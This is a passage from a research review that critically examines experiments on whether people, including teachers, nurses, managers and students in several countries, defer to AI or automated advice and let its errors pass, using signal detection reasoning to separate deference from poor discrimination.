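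Goulas and colleagues randomly assigned teachers to read that either a colleague or an algorithmic grading system had given the exercise a 5. They also randomly varied whether the exercise had four correct parts and deserved an 8, making the 5 too harsh, or had only one and deserved a 2, making the 5 too lenient. The mark was three points off in all four groups.

The outcome was the gap between the teacher's own mark and the fair mark. A teacher who left the 5 alone would have a gap of 3, and one who corrected it fully would have a gap of 0. The averages were:

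| | Colleague's mark | AI's mark |
|---|---|---|
| **Too harsh: 5 instead of 8** | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| **Too lenient: 5 instead of 2** | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI. The two averages differ by 0.20 points. After Goulas and colleagues adjusted for differences between the teachers, such as age, education, subject and how generously they usually marked, the difference was 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). Their headline figure, a gap 22% larger under the AI label, uses the adjusted difference. The unadjusted averages give about 14%.

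For lenient marks, the label made no statistically significant difference, but that estimate is much less precise. Its confidence interval runs from −0.63 to 0.41, so it does not rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. However, Goulas and colleagues report that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks when they analysed all the teachers together.

Most of the error teachers left in place had little to do with AI. Even when a colleague had supposedly given the harsh mark, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.38 points away from the fair one. This is an example of anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift towards a number they have already seen. The effect was somewhat stronger when the harsh mark was labelled as coming from an AI.

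#### Why this looks like deference to competence

Goulas and colleagues gave the AI no rank. The teachers in effect compared it with a colleague of equal standing, and they made the final decision on the mark. If politeness had guided them, they would have corrected the AI more freely than the colleague, because only the colleague could take offence. But the survey was anonymous and the colleague was imaginary, so the teachers had little reason to be polite.

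Rank also does not easily explain why teachers accepted the AI's harsh marks more readily than its lenient ones. If they thought the AI had the right to decide, they should have accepted both equally. Belief in its competence could explain the difference, because a strict marker may seem more rigorous than a lenient one. Goulas and colleagues cite psychologist Teresa Amabile's experiment *Brilliant but Cruel* (1983), in which people judged the writers of negative book reviews to be more intelligent than the writers of positive ones.

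The teachers also doubted that AI should give marks. On a scale from −5 to +5, their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.03, and their average rating of whether this was ethically acceptable was −1.33. Yet they left more of the AI's harsh marks in place, and this effect was clearest among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, those who taught humanities and those most confident with technology. The link with confidence in technology may be easier to explain by a high opinion of what AI can do than by respect for rank. The differences between groups are uncertain, because some of their confidence intervals overlap.

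Goulas and colleagues tried to test the explanation directly. After entering their mark, the teachers rated the grader's ability, fairness, intentions and sense of responsibility, and how well they understood its reasoning. In a statistical analysis, perceived ability accounted for about 73% of the AI label's effect on harsh marks and perceived responsibility for about 47%. The shares add up to more than 100% because the ratings overlap and the researchers calculated each share separately.

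This analysis is less convincing than the experiment. Goulas and colleagues conclude that the AI label made a harsh grader seem more able, which led teachers to leave its mark alone. But they also report that teachers rated the human grader as more able than the AI whether the marks were harsh or lenient, though the gap was smaller for harsh marks. These findings are inconsistent as reported, because if the AI label lowered the ability rating and teachers deferred more to graders they thought able, the lower rating should have made them correct the AI more. The order of the questions is another weakness, since teachers who had left a mark alone may have rated the grader highly to justify their choice.

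#### Why one country cannot show a cultural effect

The experiment shows that a label changed how teachers marked, but all of them worked in Greece, so it can't show that Greek norms about authority were the reason. If Danish teachers responded to the label in the same way, the difference of 0.30 points would reflect something that people in both countries share. If they ignored it, that would at least be consistent with a cultural explanation.

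Goulas and colleagues did not measure each teacher's power distance to see whether the more deferential ones corrected the AI less, though that comparison within Greece could have helped. To learn whether over-reliance differs between countries, researchers need to run experiments with the same task in several of them.

The task was also unlike ordinary marking. No real student would suffer from a wrong mark, the typical teacher finished the survey in about seven minutes, and the list of correct answers removed most of the difficulty. Goulas and colleagues deliberately made the error easy to find so they could attribute any difference to the label alone. Teachers marking a long essay at the end of a tiring day might rely on the AI more, or might trust their own judgement more.

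### When the human adviser is the expert

The colleague in the Greek experiment had no special reputation. In *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*, Rieger, Roesler and Manzey (2022) described the human adviser as highly experienced, and people then trusted the human more than the machine.

Rieger and colleagues ran three online experiments between November 2020 and April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Participants assessed loan applications, simulated X-rays or containers at an imaginary chemical plant. They received advice from an AI, an older kind of decision software that followed fixed rules, or an experienced colleague. The researchers told all participants that the adviser was more than 90% reliable.

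On a scale from 0 to 100, participants who assessed loans gave the colleague an average trust rating of 85 and the AI 76. With X-rays the ratings were 83 and 66, and with the chemical plant 79 and 67. Participants rated the AI and the older software similarly. If people generally saw machines as superior experts, they should have rated the AI higher. How much people trust a machine seems to depend partly on which human they compare it with.

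Behaviour didn't follow trust closely, however. In the loan experiment, participants departed from the advice by about the same amount whether it came from a colleague or a machine.

Half of the participants received one obviously wrong recommendation out of ten. In the loan task, the adviser recommended a full loan for someone with no job and a lot of debt. Rieger and colleagues excluded all 77 people who followed the wrong advice exactly, about one in six of those who saw it, because the researchers could not tell whether these people had trusted the adviser too much or had not been paying attention. The exclusion is reasonable in a study of trust, but it removes the participants who let the error through, and the paper does not report how many of them were following the AI and how many the colleague.

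The preference for humans reversed when participants imagined having their own loan application assessed: they gave the AI 3.7 on a seven-point scale and a human 2.8. Rieger and colleagues suggest that people expect a machine to be more consistent and less biased. A machine that seems impartial might therefore gain some of a judge's authority, although even the AI's rating was below the middle of the scale. An overseer who prefers to be judged by a machine might still overrule its decisions about other people.

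### Giving a machine a rank

An experiment on deference to rank has to give the machine a rank and hold its competence constant. Gall and Stanton (2024) tried this in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less*. Their 31 participants played a simple air traffic control game, guiding aircraft past enemy fire and away from each other while an artificial teammate suggested routes. Participants could accept, reject or ignore a suggestion, or steer the aircraft themselves.

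Every participant had the military rank of two stars. The teammate had one, two or three stars and looked either like a person or like a machine. All the teammates made errors at the same rate, so participants who judged them by the quality of their advice had no reason to favour one over another.

Gall and Stanton found that the odds of a participant accepting a suggestion were about 1.6 times as high when it came from a one-star subordinate as when it came from a three-star superior, whether or not the teammate was human-like. They had expected participants to accept more advice from a human-like superior than from a human-like subordinate, as soldiers might. Participants also blamed the three-star human-like teammate more than the one-star version when a mission went badly.

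Gall and Stanton's results don't establish that people distrust machines of high rank, because the stars apparently did not make participants feel that they were working with a superior. After each mission, participants rated whether their teammate had been a follower or a leader, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was between 3.7 and 4.0 for all six teammates, whatever their rank. Gall and Stanton advise caution about every result that involves rank. Their analysis also seems to treat more than 8,000 decisions by 31 people as independent, which makes a chance difference look more reliable than it is. And because the analysis does not separate good advice from bad, it can't show whether participants relied too much on the one-star teammate or made better use of it.

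The participants also scored fairly low on power distance, averaging 2.9 out of 7, so even with a more convincing superior, the experiment would have shown little about people from more hierarchical backgrounds.

Earlier experiments that Gall and Stanton review point to a different effect of rank. In two of them, people worked with a robot that was their subordinate, equal or supervisor. They blamed the robot more for failures when it was the supervisor, and in one of the two they also felt less responsible for the task. In another experiment, people who played a labyrinth game considered a robot follower more competent and trustworthy than a robot leader. So people may hand responsibility to a machine of higher rank without thinking it is better at the job. This could be dangerous when people oversee AI, because a nurse who expects the tool to be blamed for mistakes has less reason to look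 up from the screen at the patient, even if she doesn't think highly of the tool's advice.

### Obeying a robot

Other researchers have studied whether people obey robots. They often model their experiments on those of the psychologist Stanley Milgram, who found in the 1960s that many people would give a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks because an experimenter told them to continue. The robot experiments usually involve something milder, such as a long and boring task.

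*Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) reviews experiments with mixed results. In one, people who had to continue a tedious computer task protested more when a robot was in charge than when a human was. In another, people were less likely to comply with punishments that a robot administered. Both results suggest that a machine has less authority than a person in the same position. People did comply more with a robot security guard when they perceived it as more human-like, but several other experiments found that a human-like appearance made no significant difference.

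The review also describes an experiment in which participants worked in a team with a human and a robot. Whichever of the two had authority influenced participants significantly more. This result is better evidence than the stars in Gall and Stanton's game that people can treat a machine as a superior when its role gives it authority. It doesn't show that people treat an AI system that only makes recommendations the same way.

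Most of these experiments test whether people carry out a machine's request, which is different from accepting its claims. In *A Matter of Height* (2025), a short or tall robot entered the room after participants had finished a task and invited them to fill in a 300-question questionnaire. The study measured compliance by how many questions they agreed to answer. Participants who complied had to put up with some boredom, but they didn't have to decide whether the robot was right, and refusing would not have corrected an error. An overseer can be unwilling to do favours for a machine and still believe what it tells her about a patient.

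It is also unclear whom people obey in such experiments. Researchers assign the robot to run the experiment, so a participant who carries on with the boring task may be obeying the university rather than the robot. A triage tool could similarly get its authority from the hospital's management.

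## Do people from more deferential cultures let more machine errors pass?

The experiment with Greek teachers did not compare overseers across countries. A study that did could show whether overseers in some countries let more machine errors through. But they may do so because they find it harder to tell a wrong recommendation from a right one, rather than because they are more deferential.

### What deference predicts

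Suppose a triage tool makes 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong, and three nurses each review all of them. Anna overrides 14 of the wrong recommendations and 8 of the right ones. Beth is as good as Anna at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, but she is more deferential and overrides the tool only when she feels very sure. Carol is no more deferential than Anna, but she is worse at spotting wrong recommendations.

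| | Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | Right recommendations rejected (of 80) | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anna** | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| **Beth, more deferential** | 11 | 2 | 13 |
| **Carol, worse at telling right from wrong** | 9 | 15 | 24 |

Beth and Carol both let more errors through than Anna does. Deference raises over-reliance and lowers under-reliance, while poor discrimination raises both. A researcher who counted only the errors that got through might conclude that Carol, like Beth, is deferential.

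Signal detection theory, which psychologists adapted from work on radar in the 1950s, separates the two causes. It needs two proportions for each nurse: H, the share of wrong recommendations that she overrides, and F, the share of right recommendations that she overrides. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.7) is 0.52 and z(0.1) is −1.28. Then:

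discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A nurse with a higher d′ is better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones, and a nurse with a higher c needs stronger evidence before she overrides. Anna's H is 14/20 = 0.7 and her F is 8/80 = 0.1, so her d′ is 0.52 + 1.28 = 1.8 and her c is 0.38. Beth's d′ is also 1.8, but her c is 1.04. Carol has the same c as Anna and a lower d′ of 1.0.

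Beth makes one fewer mistake than Anna in total, because a tool that is right four times out of five is usually worth following. She may still be the more dangerous overseer if the errors she accepts leave urgent patients waiting.

Real deference may be harder to recognise than Beth's. People who see a machine as an authority might also check its output less, which would leave them with less information for telling correct output from errors. Deference would then increase over-reliance in two ways, and it could either increase or decrease under-reliance. An experiment should therefore record how often people check as well as what they decide.

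### Five drones and three countries

Chien's 2016 dissertation, on older automation, comes close to this design. Chien recruited 120 students at one university in each of the United States, Taiwan and Turkey. After 20 minutes of training, each student controlled five simulated drones in two ten-minute sessions. The drones flew twice as fast in one session as in the other.

When a drone reached its destination, the student saw a blurry aerial picture and had to decide whether it contained a particular enemy target. An automated target finder marked the picture with a coloured frame. Red meant the target was probably in the picture, yellow that it might be, and green that it probably wasn't. Red and green frames were right 80% of the time for everyone. Yellow frames were right 80% of the time for half of the students and 20% for the other half. Before deciding, students could press a button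 and wait three seconds for a sharper picture.

The main results, as averages for each country, were:

| | United States | Taiwan | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Followed the target finder** | 66% | 67% | 66% |
| **Over-reliance** | 12% | 14% | 16% |
| **Under-reliance** | 6% | 6% | 8% |
| **Appropriate reliance** | 82% | 80% | 76% |
| **Checked the sharper picture** | 48% | 51% | 42% |

The reliance percentages are shares of all decisions. Turkish students both over-relied and under-relied significantly more often than either of the other groups.

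This resembles Carol's pattern more than Beth's. The Turkish students rejected more correct recommendations than the other students did, and they followed the target finder no more often. If they had let errors through because they were reluctant to override, they should have rejected fewer correct recommendations.

Chien's figures can be used for a rough signal detection analysis, which he did not do for this comparison. If the first row of the table covers the same decisions as the next three, about 60% of the recommendations were right in each country. On that assumption, American students accepted about 30% of the wrong recommendations, Taiwanese students 34% and Turkish students 38%. They rejected about 10%, 10% and 14% of the right ones, respectively.

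That gives a d′ of about 1.8 for the Americans, 1.7 for the Taiwanese and 1.4 for the Turks. The criterion hardly differs, at 0.38, 0.43 and 0.39. So the Turkish students were less accurate than the Americans at deciding when to override the machine, but they do not seem to have needed stronger evidence before doing it. The calculation uses rounded percentages and pools students whose target finders differed greatly in quality, so small differences in these numbers mean little.

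Part of the Turkish students' difficulty had nothing to do with accepting advice. The students also had to keep the drones from colliding, and some had no automated help with this, so they had no advice about routes to defer to. In that group, collision damage averaged 22 points among Turkish students and 16 among both Americans and Taiwanese. Less practice with video games, less effort, a clumsier translation or differences between the three universities could all produce such a gap.

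Chien's statistical tests also seem to count each student's two sessions as if they came from different people. This makes the differences between countries look more certain than they are.

#### After the first failure

The gap was widest just after a student's first failure with the target finder. Students then over-relied on it in 33% of decisions in the United States, 34% in Taiwan and 45% in Turkey. Turkish students relied on it appropriately 39% of the time, compared with 53% for Americans and 55% for Taiwanese.

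Chien counted a failure whenever a student accepted a wrong recommendation or rejected a right one, so in some cases the machine had been right and the student wrong. The Turkish students' results are therefore not clear evidence that they still trusted a machine that had just failed them. After the first failure, Taiwanese students followed the target finder most often, at 65%, compared with 62% for Turkish students and 56% for Americans.

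Chien treats the higher Taiwanese figure as confirmation that his Taiwanese group keeps relying on unreliable automation, but the difference from the Americans had a p-value of 0.082, above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The wide gap in over-reliance also did not last. Across all the decisions students made after failures, the rate was 20% in both the United States and Turkey and 16% in Taiwan.

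#### Who checked the machine

Chien argued that people from more hierarchical societies monitor authorities less. If so, the students who accept hierarchy most should have pressed the check button least.

Taiwanese students scored highest on the power distance questionnaire. They also checked most when the target finder was reliable, asking for the sharper picture in 55% of cases, compared with 47% for Americans and 41% for Turks. They asked for it in 72% of cases with red frames, which marked the machine's highest-confidence detections. When the target finder was unreliable, the three groups did not differ significantly.

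The Taiwanese students checked the reliable machine more than the unreliable one, which is a little odd because a reliable machine has fewer errors to find. The extra checks may have used up time without helping much, since the Americans found about as many targets with fewer checks. But the Taiwanese students verified nearly three-quarters of the machine's most confident claims, so it is hard to call them blindly deferential.

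#### Routes with and without an explanation

Some students had a second automated aid that proposed new routes when two drones were about to collide. They could accept a new route with one click. One version of the aid gave no explanation, and another also highlighted the conflict on the map.

| | United States | Taiwan | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New routes accepted, no explanation** | 6.6 | 11.3 | 4.3 |
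| **New routes accepted, conflict highlighted** | 13.4 | 14.7 | 13.0 |
| **Collision damage, no explanation** | 14.2 | 12.5 | 21.4 |
| **Collision damage, conflict highlighted** | 9.4 | 8.9 | 10.4 |

Without an explanation, Taiwanese students accepted significantly more routes than American or Turkish students. Chien took this to show automation bias in a culture where people accept recommendations they don't fully understand. When the aid highlighted the conflict, American students accepted twice as many routes as before and Turkish students three times as many, and the three groups no longer differed significantly.

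The Taiwanese students do seem more willing to accept an unexplained recommendation. But the route aid didn't test whether they would let errors pass, because Chien planted errors only in the target finder. Accepting a route was usually a good idea, and the students who accepted most had the least collision damage. The routes weren't perfect, since damage from flying through danger zones was slightly higher with the new routes than with no aid, though it was small in every group.

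So the behaviour that looked most deferential in the experiment may have been good judgement. It would have been poor judgement for the Taiwanese students to accept as many routes from an aid that was often wrong. Also, only 30 students per country used each version of the aid, which is few for a comparison between nations.

### Why power distance does not explain the pattern

Over-reliance on the target finder rose with Hofstede's country scores for power distance, and both were highest for Turkey and lowest for the United States. But the students' own answers put Taiwan highest in power distance and Turkey lowest, so by that measure the Turkish students were the least deferential group and still let through the most errors.

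The number of unexplained routes accepted instead matches the ranking from the students' answers, with Taiwan first, the United States second and Turkey third. The checking results contradict that ranking, because the group with the highest power distance checked most and the group with the lowest checked least. Each ranking therefore conflicts with some of the results. Three countries can be ordered in only six ways, so any ranking has a one-in-six chance of matching a given measure by luck, and Chien reported so many measures that some would probably match by luck.

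Besides using power distance, Chien sorted the countries into three cultural types. In a "dignity" culture such as the United States, people judge their worth by their own standards and readily trust strangers. In a "face" culture such as Taiwan, people's worth depends on how others regard them within a stable hierarchy. In an "honour" culture such as Turkey, people guard a reputation for toughness and are slower to trust.

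The last type fits one of Chien's findings well. Turkish students trusted automation least before the experiment, averaging 3.26 out of 5, compared with 3.48 in Taiwan and 3.69 in the United States. He expected this lower trust to make people from honour cultures such as Turkey's underuse automation. But the Turkish students followed the target finder as often as everyone else and over-relied on it most. Across all three countries, students with more trust in the target finder tended to over-rely on it slightly less (a correlation of −0.14).

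His argument about Taiwan is also inconsistent. He predicted more reliance there because face cultures have high power distance, but Turkey had a higher power distance score than Taiwan in the data he used.

A better test would compare each student's power distance with that student's over-reliance. Chien reports almost no correlation between power distance and general trust in automation (0.05), but does not report the correlation between power distance and over-reliance.

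### Measuring individuals instead of countries

More recently, Schwanz, Lui and colleagues (2025) at the US Air Force Research Laboratory compared individuals in this way, using an AI. In *The Impact of Cultural Values on Human-AI Collaboration in a Decision-Making Task*, they tested 103 people at a university in the American Midwest, 81% of whom were South Asian. In each of 1,155 trials, participants looked at a display of small squares and diamonds for three seconds and judged which shape was more common.

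In one block of trials, an AI showed participants its answer, which was right 80% of the time. In another, the AI was right 60% of the time, and a third block had no AI. An eye tracker recorded where participants looked, and a questionnaire measured their power distance.

Participants who scored higher on power distance answered faster, by roughly 0.08 seconds for each point on the scale, compared with an average answer time of about 1.55 seconds. Their eyes also made about half a pause fewer, out of nearly four. But they were neither more nor less accurate.

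Schwanz and colleagues suggest that people with higher power distance may have seen the accurate AI as an authority and relied on it to decide faster. They suggest that the inaccurate AI did not help similarly because people regarded it as an unreliable authority. This explanation draws on earlier work by Chi and colleagues, who linked higher power distance to higher expectations of AI and less tolerance for its mistakes.

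Deference to the AI is an unlikely explanation, because the pattern also appeared in trials without AI. In those trials, higher power distance was associated with the same 0.08-second reduction in answer time and a similar reduction in eye movements. People with higher power distance may simply have worked faster, perhaps because they were keener to finish or more practised at such tasks.

There was also little over-reliance to explain. Participants were right 93% of the time whether they had the better AI, the worse AI or none, so they outperformed both AIs. When the AI was wrong in 40 of every 100 trials, participants made only about 7 mistakes, so they rejected at least 33 of its 40 wrong answers. Even a deferential person has good reason to ignore the AI on a task this easy. Deference might have been more apparent on a harder task, where the AI was usually better than the person.

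The effects of other values depended on the AI. Participants who scored higher on collectivism, which means giving more weight to the group than to the individual, were slightly less accurate in two of the three types of trial when they worked without AI, but not when they worked with it. The AI may have helped them. However, Schwanz and colleagues examined five cultural values, four outcomes and nine combinations of trial type and AI. With 180 possible relationships, several would probably look significant by chance.

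#### Values that predicted questioning

Gupta and colleagues' survey of Americans found no effect of power distance on willingness to question biased AI recommendations. People were more willing to question the AI if they scored higher on collectivism, on uncertainty avoidance (discomfort with unclear situations) or on what Hofstede called masculinity, measured here by statements such as a preference for men in senior jobs. On a scale from 1 to 5, an extra point of collectivism was associated with 0.23 points more willingness to question racial bias and 0.18 points more for gender bias.

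The result for collectivism is useful because people often group collectivism and deference together as "Eastern" values. Gupta and colleagues had expected collectivists to question the AI more because they would care about unfair treatment of others. If that explanation is right, concern for the group can make people more willing to challenge a machine, even where respect for rank might discourage them from challenging a manager.

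The survey detected some cultural effects, so a poor questionnaire alone doesn't explain why it found none for power distance. But respondents who scored high on power distance also tended to score high on masculinity and collectivism. Because Gupta and colleagues analysed all these values together, some of the effect of power distance may have been attributed to the others.

The survey also included no fair recommendations, so a person who questions everything would score as high as someone who is good at recognising bias. In signal detection terms, it measured the hit rate but not the false-alarm rate.

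### Advice from a simulated colleague

Psychologists studied how people use each other's advice for decades before the recent interest in AI, but few compared cultures. Such comparisons easily go wrong. In 2012, for example, Mercier and colleagues found that Japanese students took more advice than French students. But some questions were about facts such as the year Marilyn Monroe died, and the Japanese students' first answers were much less accurate, which gave them more reason to take advice whatever their culture.

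Schultze and Chen (2025), in *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*, designed a task that needs no local knowledge. They asked 142 Chinese and 149 German students to estimate yearly rainfall in 12 unnamed regions. For each region, the students had either three or six imperfect measurements. They wrote down a first estimate, then saw the estimate of a fictional colleague who had three or six different measurements, and could revise their own. The weight they gave the advice was:

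weight = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − advice)

A student who first estimates 1,000 millimetres, sees advice of 1,200 and settles on 1,050 has given the advice a weight of 0.25. The weight is 0 if the student ignores the advice and 1 if the student adopts it completely.

Chinese students gave a colleague's advice an average weight of 0.44, and German students gave it 0.37. The student and the colleague had equally good information on average, so the best average weight was 0.5. Both groups gave the advice too little weight, but the Chinese students came closer to the ideal. German students most often ignored the advice, while Chinese students most often averaged it with their own estimate. Chinese students were no better at averaging the measurements they started with, so greater skill at arithmetic does not explain the difference.

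Chinese students were also less sensitive to how good the advice was. When the colleague had six measurements instead of three, the best weight to give the advice rose by about 17 percentage points. German students raised the weight they gave it by 9 points and Chinese students by 5. German students also gave advice less weight when they had more measurements of their own, as they should, but Chinese students made no clear adjustment.

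If people treated an AI system's estimates the same way, the Chinese pattern would help when the system was about as good as the person and hurt when it was much worse. A person who gives every estimate a weight of 0.44 moves 44% of the way from their own number to the machine's, even when the machine is badly wrong.

However, the study does not show deference to authority. The colleague had no higher rank, and Schultze and Chen told the students that a computer simulated the advice to match what an average participant would say. They think the most likely explanation is a preference for compromise in a more collectivist culture. They also consider that Chinese students may have worked harder to please the experimenter, since averaging two numbers takes more effort than keeping the first one. In that case, the students would have been deferring to the experimenter and accepting more of the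 advice as a side effect.

The gap of 7 percentage points between the countries is also small compared with the differences between experiments. In earlier German studies, the average weight of advice ranged from less than 20% to almost 80%, depending on the task and the adviser. In Chinese studies, it ranged from 24% to 65%. The task is therefore probably a better predictor of how much an overseer will accept than the overseer's nationality.

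### Nine countries without a comparison between them

The largest experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), had enough participants to compare countries properly. It recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants looked at partly hidden pictures of military aircraft for seven or ten seconds and decided whether each was friendly or hostile.

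After most answers, participants received a suggestion from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser had finished its testing and training, and whether the suggestion was right. Participants could then keep their answer or switch.

They switched in 23% of these cases. About half of the suggestions would have matched the participant's first answer by chance, so if participants rarely abandoned an answer the adviser had confirmed, they switched in a little under half of the disagreements. They switched more often for the human than for the AI when the adviser had been thoroughly tested, but more often for the AI when the adviser was still in training.

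Knowledge of AI also mattered. Horowitz and Kahn estimated that when AI advised them, people with the least knowledge and experience of it switched about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Familiarity with AI can differ between countries, so a gap in reliance between two countries could come from that difference rather than from norms about authority.

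Horowitz and Kahn report no results by country. They included each participant's country in their analysis only to remove average differences between nations before studying other factors. This is a normal way to study the effect of experience with AI, but it leaves out the comparison between cultures. The countries range from 31 (Sweden) to 93 (Russia) on Hofstede's power distance index, so a new analysis of the same data could test whether people in higher-scoring countries let more machine errors pass.

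Such an analysis would have to look separately at right and wrong suggestions, because switching is over-reliance only when a person gives up a correct answer for an incorrect one. The reverse is an improvement. The task would also be a weakness, since participants in the practice rounds identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of 5, barely better than tossing a coin. Someone who is guessing has little reason to keep their own answer, so switching may be sensible rather than deferential.

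*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) examines automation bias among cadets at the US Military Academy. Cadets live in a strict hierarchy, which makes them interesting for research on deference, but researchers can't separate the effects of military training from those of national culture using a sample from one American institution.

#### Surveys of attitudes to AI

Surveys cover more countries than experiments do, but they mostly measure whether people trust or accept AI. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a review, cites a University of Queensland and KPMG survey that found large differences in trust between Western countries and emerging economies such as India and Brazil. The review describes such cultural differences as poorly understood.

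Politics may be part of the reason. Kiss and Rosa-García (2025) found that differences in democracy partly explain why AI is more accepted in emerging countries. Their results on political regimes held when they took individualism and collectivism into account.

These surveys don't show that Indian or Brazilian overseers let more errors through, because a person can think highly of AI in general and still check a particular output carefully. In Chien's experiment, the group that trusted automation least over-relied on it most.

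### The evidence side by side

Of the experiments and surveys that measured how people respond to advice, only Chien's study reports both over-reliance and under-reliance for several countries. Chien used automation from before the current generation of AI, and the results look more like people struggling to tell correct advice from incorrect advice than like deference.

| Study | Design | Measure | Direction of effect |
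|---|---|---|---|
| Chien, target finder | 360 students in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey; older automation | Over-reliance and under-reliance | Both highest in Turkey, which ranks highest on power distance by country score but lowest by the students' own answers |
| Chien, new routes | Some of the same students; older automation | Routes accepted | Highest in Taiwan without an explanation; no significant gap with highlighting |
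| Schwanz and colleagues | 103 people at one US university; AI | Accuracy, speed and eye movements | Higher power distance: faster, with fewer eye pauses, even without AI; no difference in accuracy |
| Gupta and colleagues | 387 Americans; imagined AI decisions | Willingness to question biased outputs | No effect of power distance; more questioning with higher collectivism |
| Schultze and Chen | 291 students in China and Germany; simulated colleague of equal standing | Weight given to advice | Higher in China, with less adjustment for quality; deference to rank not tested |
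| Horowitz and Kahn | About 9,000 adults in nine countries; AI or human analyst | Switching answers after advice | No results by country |

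## Does it matter whether an employer or the state backs the machine?

An AI system at work usually has sponsors. A manager chose it, a director announced it, and sometimes a ministry or a court wrote rules about it. Even if a nurse doesn't see a triage tool as an authority, overriding it may mean contradicting the hospital managers who bought it, and they can hold this against her.

Most experiments on machine errors don't include an employer or state backing the machine. In Chien's drone experiment, for example, none of the students had a boss who had paid for the target finder.

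### When the boss doubts the AI

Suppose the head of one emergency department tells her nurses that she trusts the triage tool, and the head of another says that she doesn't. Deference to the tool and deference to the boss then lead to different predictions:

| | Boss praises the tool | Boss doubts the tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Nurse defers to the tool** | Few overrides | Few overrides |
| **Nurse defers to her boss** | Few overrides | Many overrides |

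Most workplaces resemble the department where the boss praises the tool, because managers rarely buy a system and then criticize it. Both kinds of deference lead to few overrides there, so an observer can't tell them apart. If superiors voice doubt about the AI, staff who defer to them should override it more often than their colleagues do.

Testing this fairly is harder than the table suggests, because a boss's doubt about the tool is also evidence. She may have seen it fail, which would give even a nurse who defers to nobody a reason to trust it less. Researchers would need to check whether nurses with high power distance react more strongly to the boss's doubt than other nurses do. They could also vary whether the boss reads the log of overrides. A nurse who treats the boss's opinion as evidence should behave the same either way, while one who wants to please the boss should change her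 behavior more when the boss reads the log.

Researchers do not yet seem to have run this experiment with overseers, but *Would I regret being different?* (Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes, 2025) compared the influence of a superior with that of colleagues. The study asked 245 people in the United Kingdom to imagine being new at a consulting firm. Depending on the version of the story, either their superior or their colleagues usually sought advice from either an AI tool or a senior analyst. The newcomer did the same or the opposite, and the client disliked the resulting report. Participants then rated their regret from 1 to 5.

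Going against the usual practice raised regret by 0.25 points. Regret was not significantly higher when the practice was the superior's. In the group averages, going against the usual practice added about 0.22 points of regret if it was the superior's and about 0.24 if it was the colleagues'. So participants felt no worse about departing from a superior's practice than from their colleagues'.

But the boss in the story only used the AI herself and never told anyone else to use it. Kornowicz and colleagues suspect that her higher status was not clear enough to participants. Participants also read about a decision that had already been made, so the experiment measured how they felt about it and not what they would have done.

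Employees may worry about how their use of AI looks even without a clear instruction. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) points out that a worker who always follows an AI may seem lazy, while one who rarely follows it may seem resistant to new technology. An overseer who cares about her image might therefore follow the AI most of the time and override it now and then to show that she is paying attention, with little regard for whether the AI is right.

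### Managers in seven countries

Only one recent study compares countries on both deference and official support for AI. In *Reliance on AI in Augmented Strategic Decision-Making*, Cerar, Minbaeva and Nell (2026) gave 172 managers in seven countries an invented scenario in which AI advised them on a strategic decision. Managers from culturally tighter countries relied on the AI more, and their reliance rose further when the government endorsed AI.

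The second result is the better evidence for deference to an institution. A government endorsement does not change the quality of the advice a manager receives. If it has more influence where people follow norms strictly, part of the reliance may be a response to the government rather than to the AI. Managers might also take the endorsement as a sign that someone competent has tested the technology. A government that warned against AI would be a useful comparison, because managers who follow official guidance should then rely on AI less.

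The study has only about 25 managers per country, which is small for such a broad conclusion. Suppose they rate their reliance on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, which is typical. The 95% margin of error for one country's average is 1.96 × 1.5 / √25, or about 0.6 points in either direction. For the gap between two countries, it is about 0.8 points. One country's managers could easily appear more reliant than another's because of which 25 happened to answer.

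A larger sample would narrow these margins, but there would still be only seven countries. If each has one tightness score, a correlation across them has to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant at the usual level. Even a correlation that strong might reflect differences between the tighter and looser countries in wealth, familiarity with AI or type of government.

Endorsement is easier to study than tightness because researchers can show an endorsement to some managers in a country and not to others. But dividing 25 managers leaves only about 12 in each group. Testing whether endorsement matters more in tight countries takes far more people than estimating a single average effect, because researchers have to estimate the effect in each country and then compare the results.

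Cultural tightness is a disputed concept. *The nature and utility of cultural tightness–looseness* (2025) argues that much of it reduces to the older contrast between individualism and collectivism, and that a society can be tight in one area of life and loose in another. People in a country with strict rules about dress or drugs might still feel free to contradict a computer. The paper also questions measures that rely on people's general impressions of their compatriots.

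Strategic decisions seldom have a known right answer, so it is hard to tell how much of the extra reliance on AI was over-reliance. Copenhagen Business School's *Why do managers across countries differ in their reliance on AI?*, which summarises the study, nevertheless presents the results as useful to companies and governments that want an advantage from AI.

### What employees think the company wants

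An overseer may follow her employer's wishes without anyone giving an order. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) studied this with 1,411 professionals in personnel and banking in Italy and Germany. In the summer of 2023, each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, deciding whom to hire or lend money to. Some decided alone, while others had advice from either a "fair" AI that ignored sex and nationality or a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

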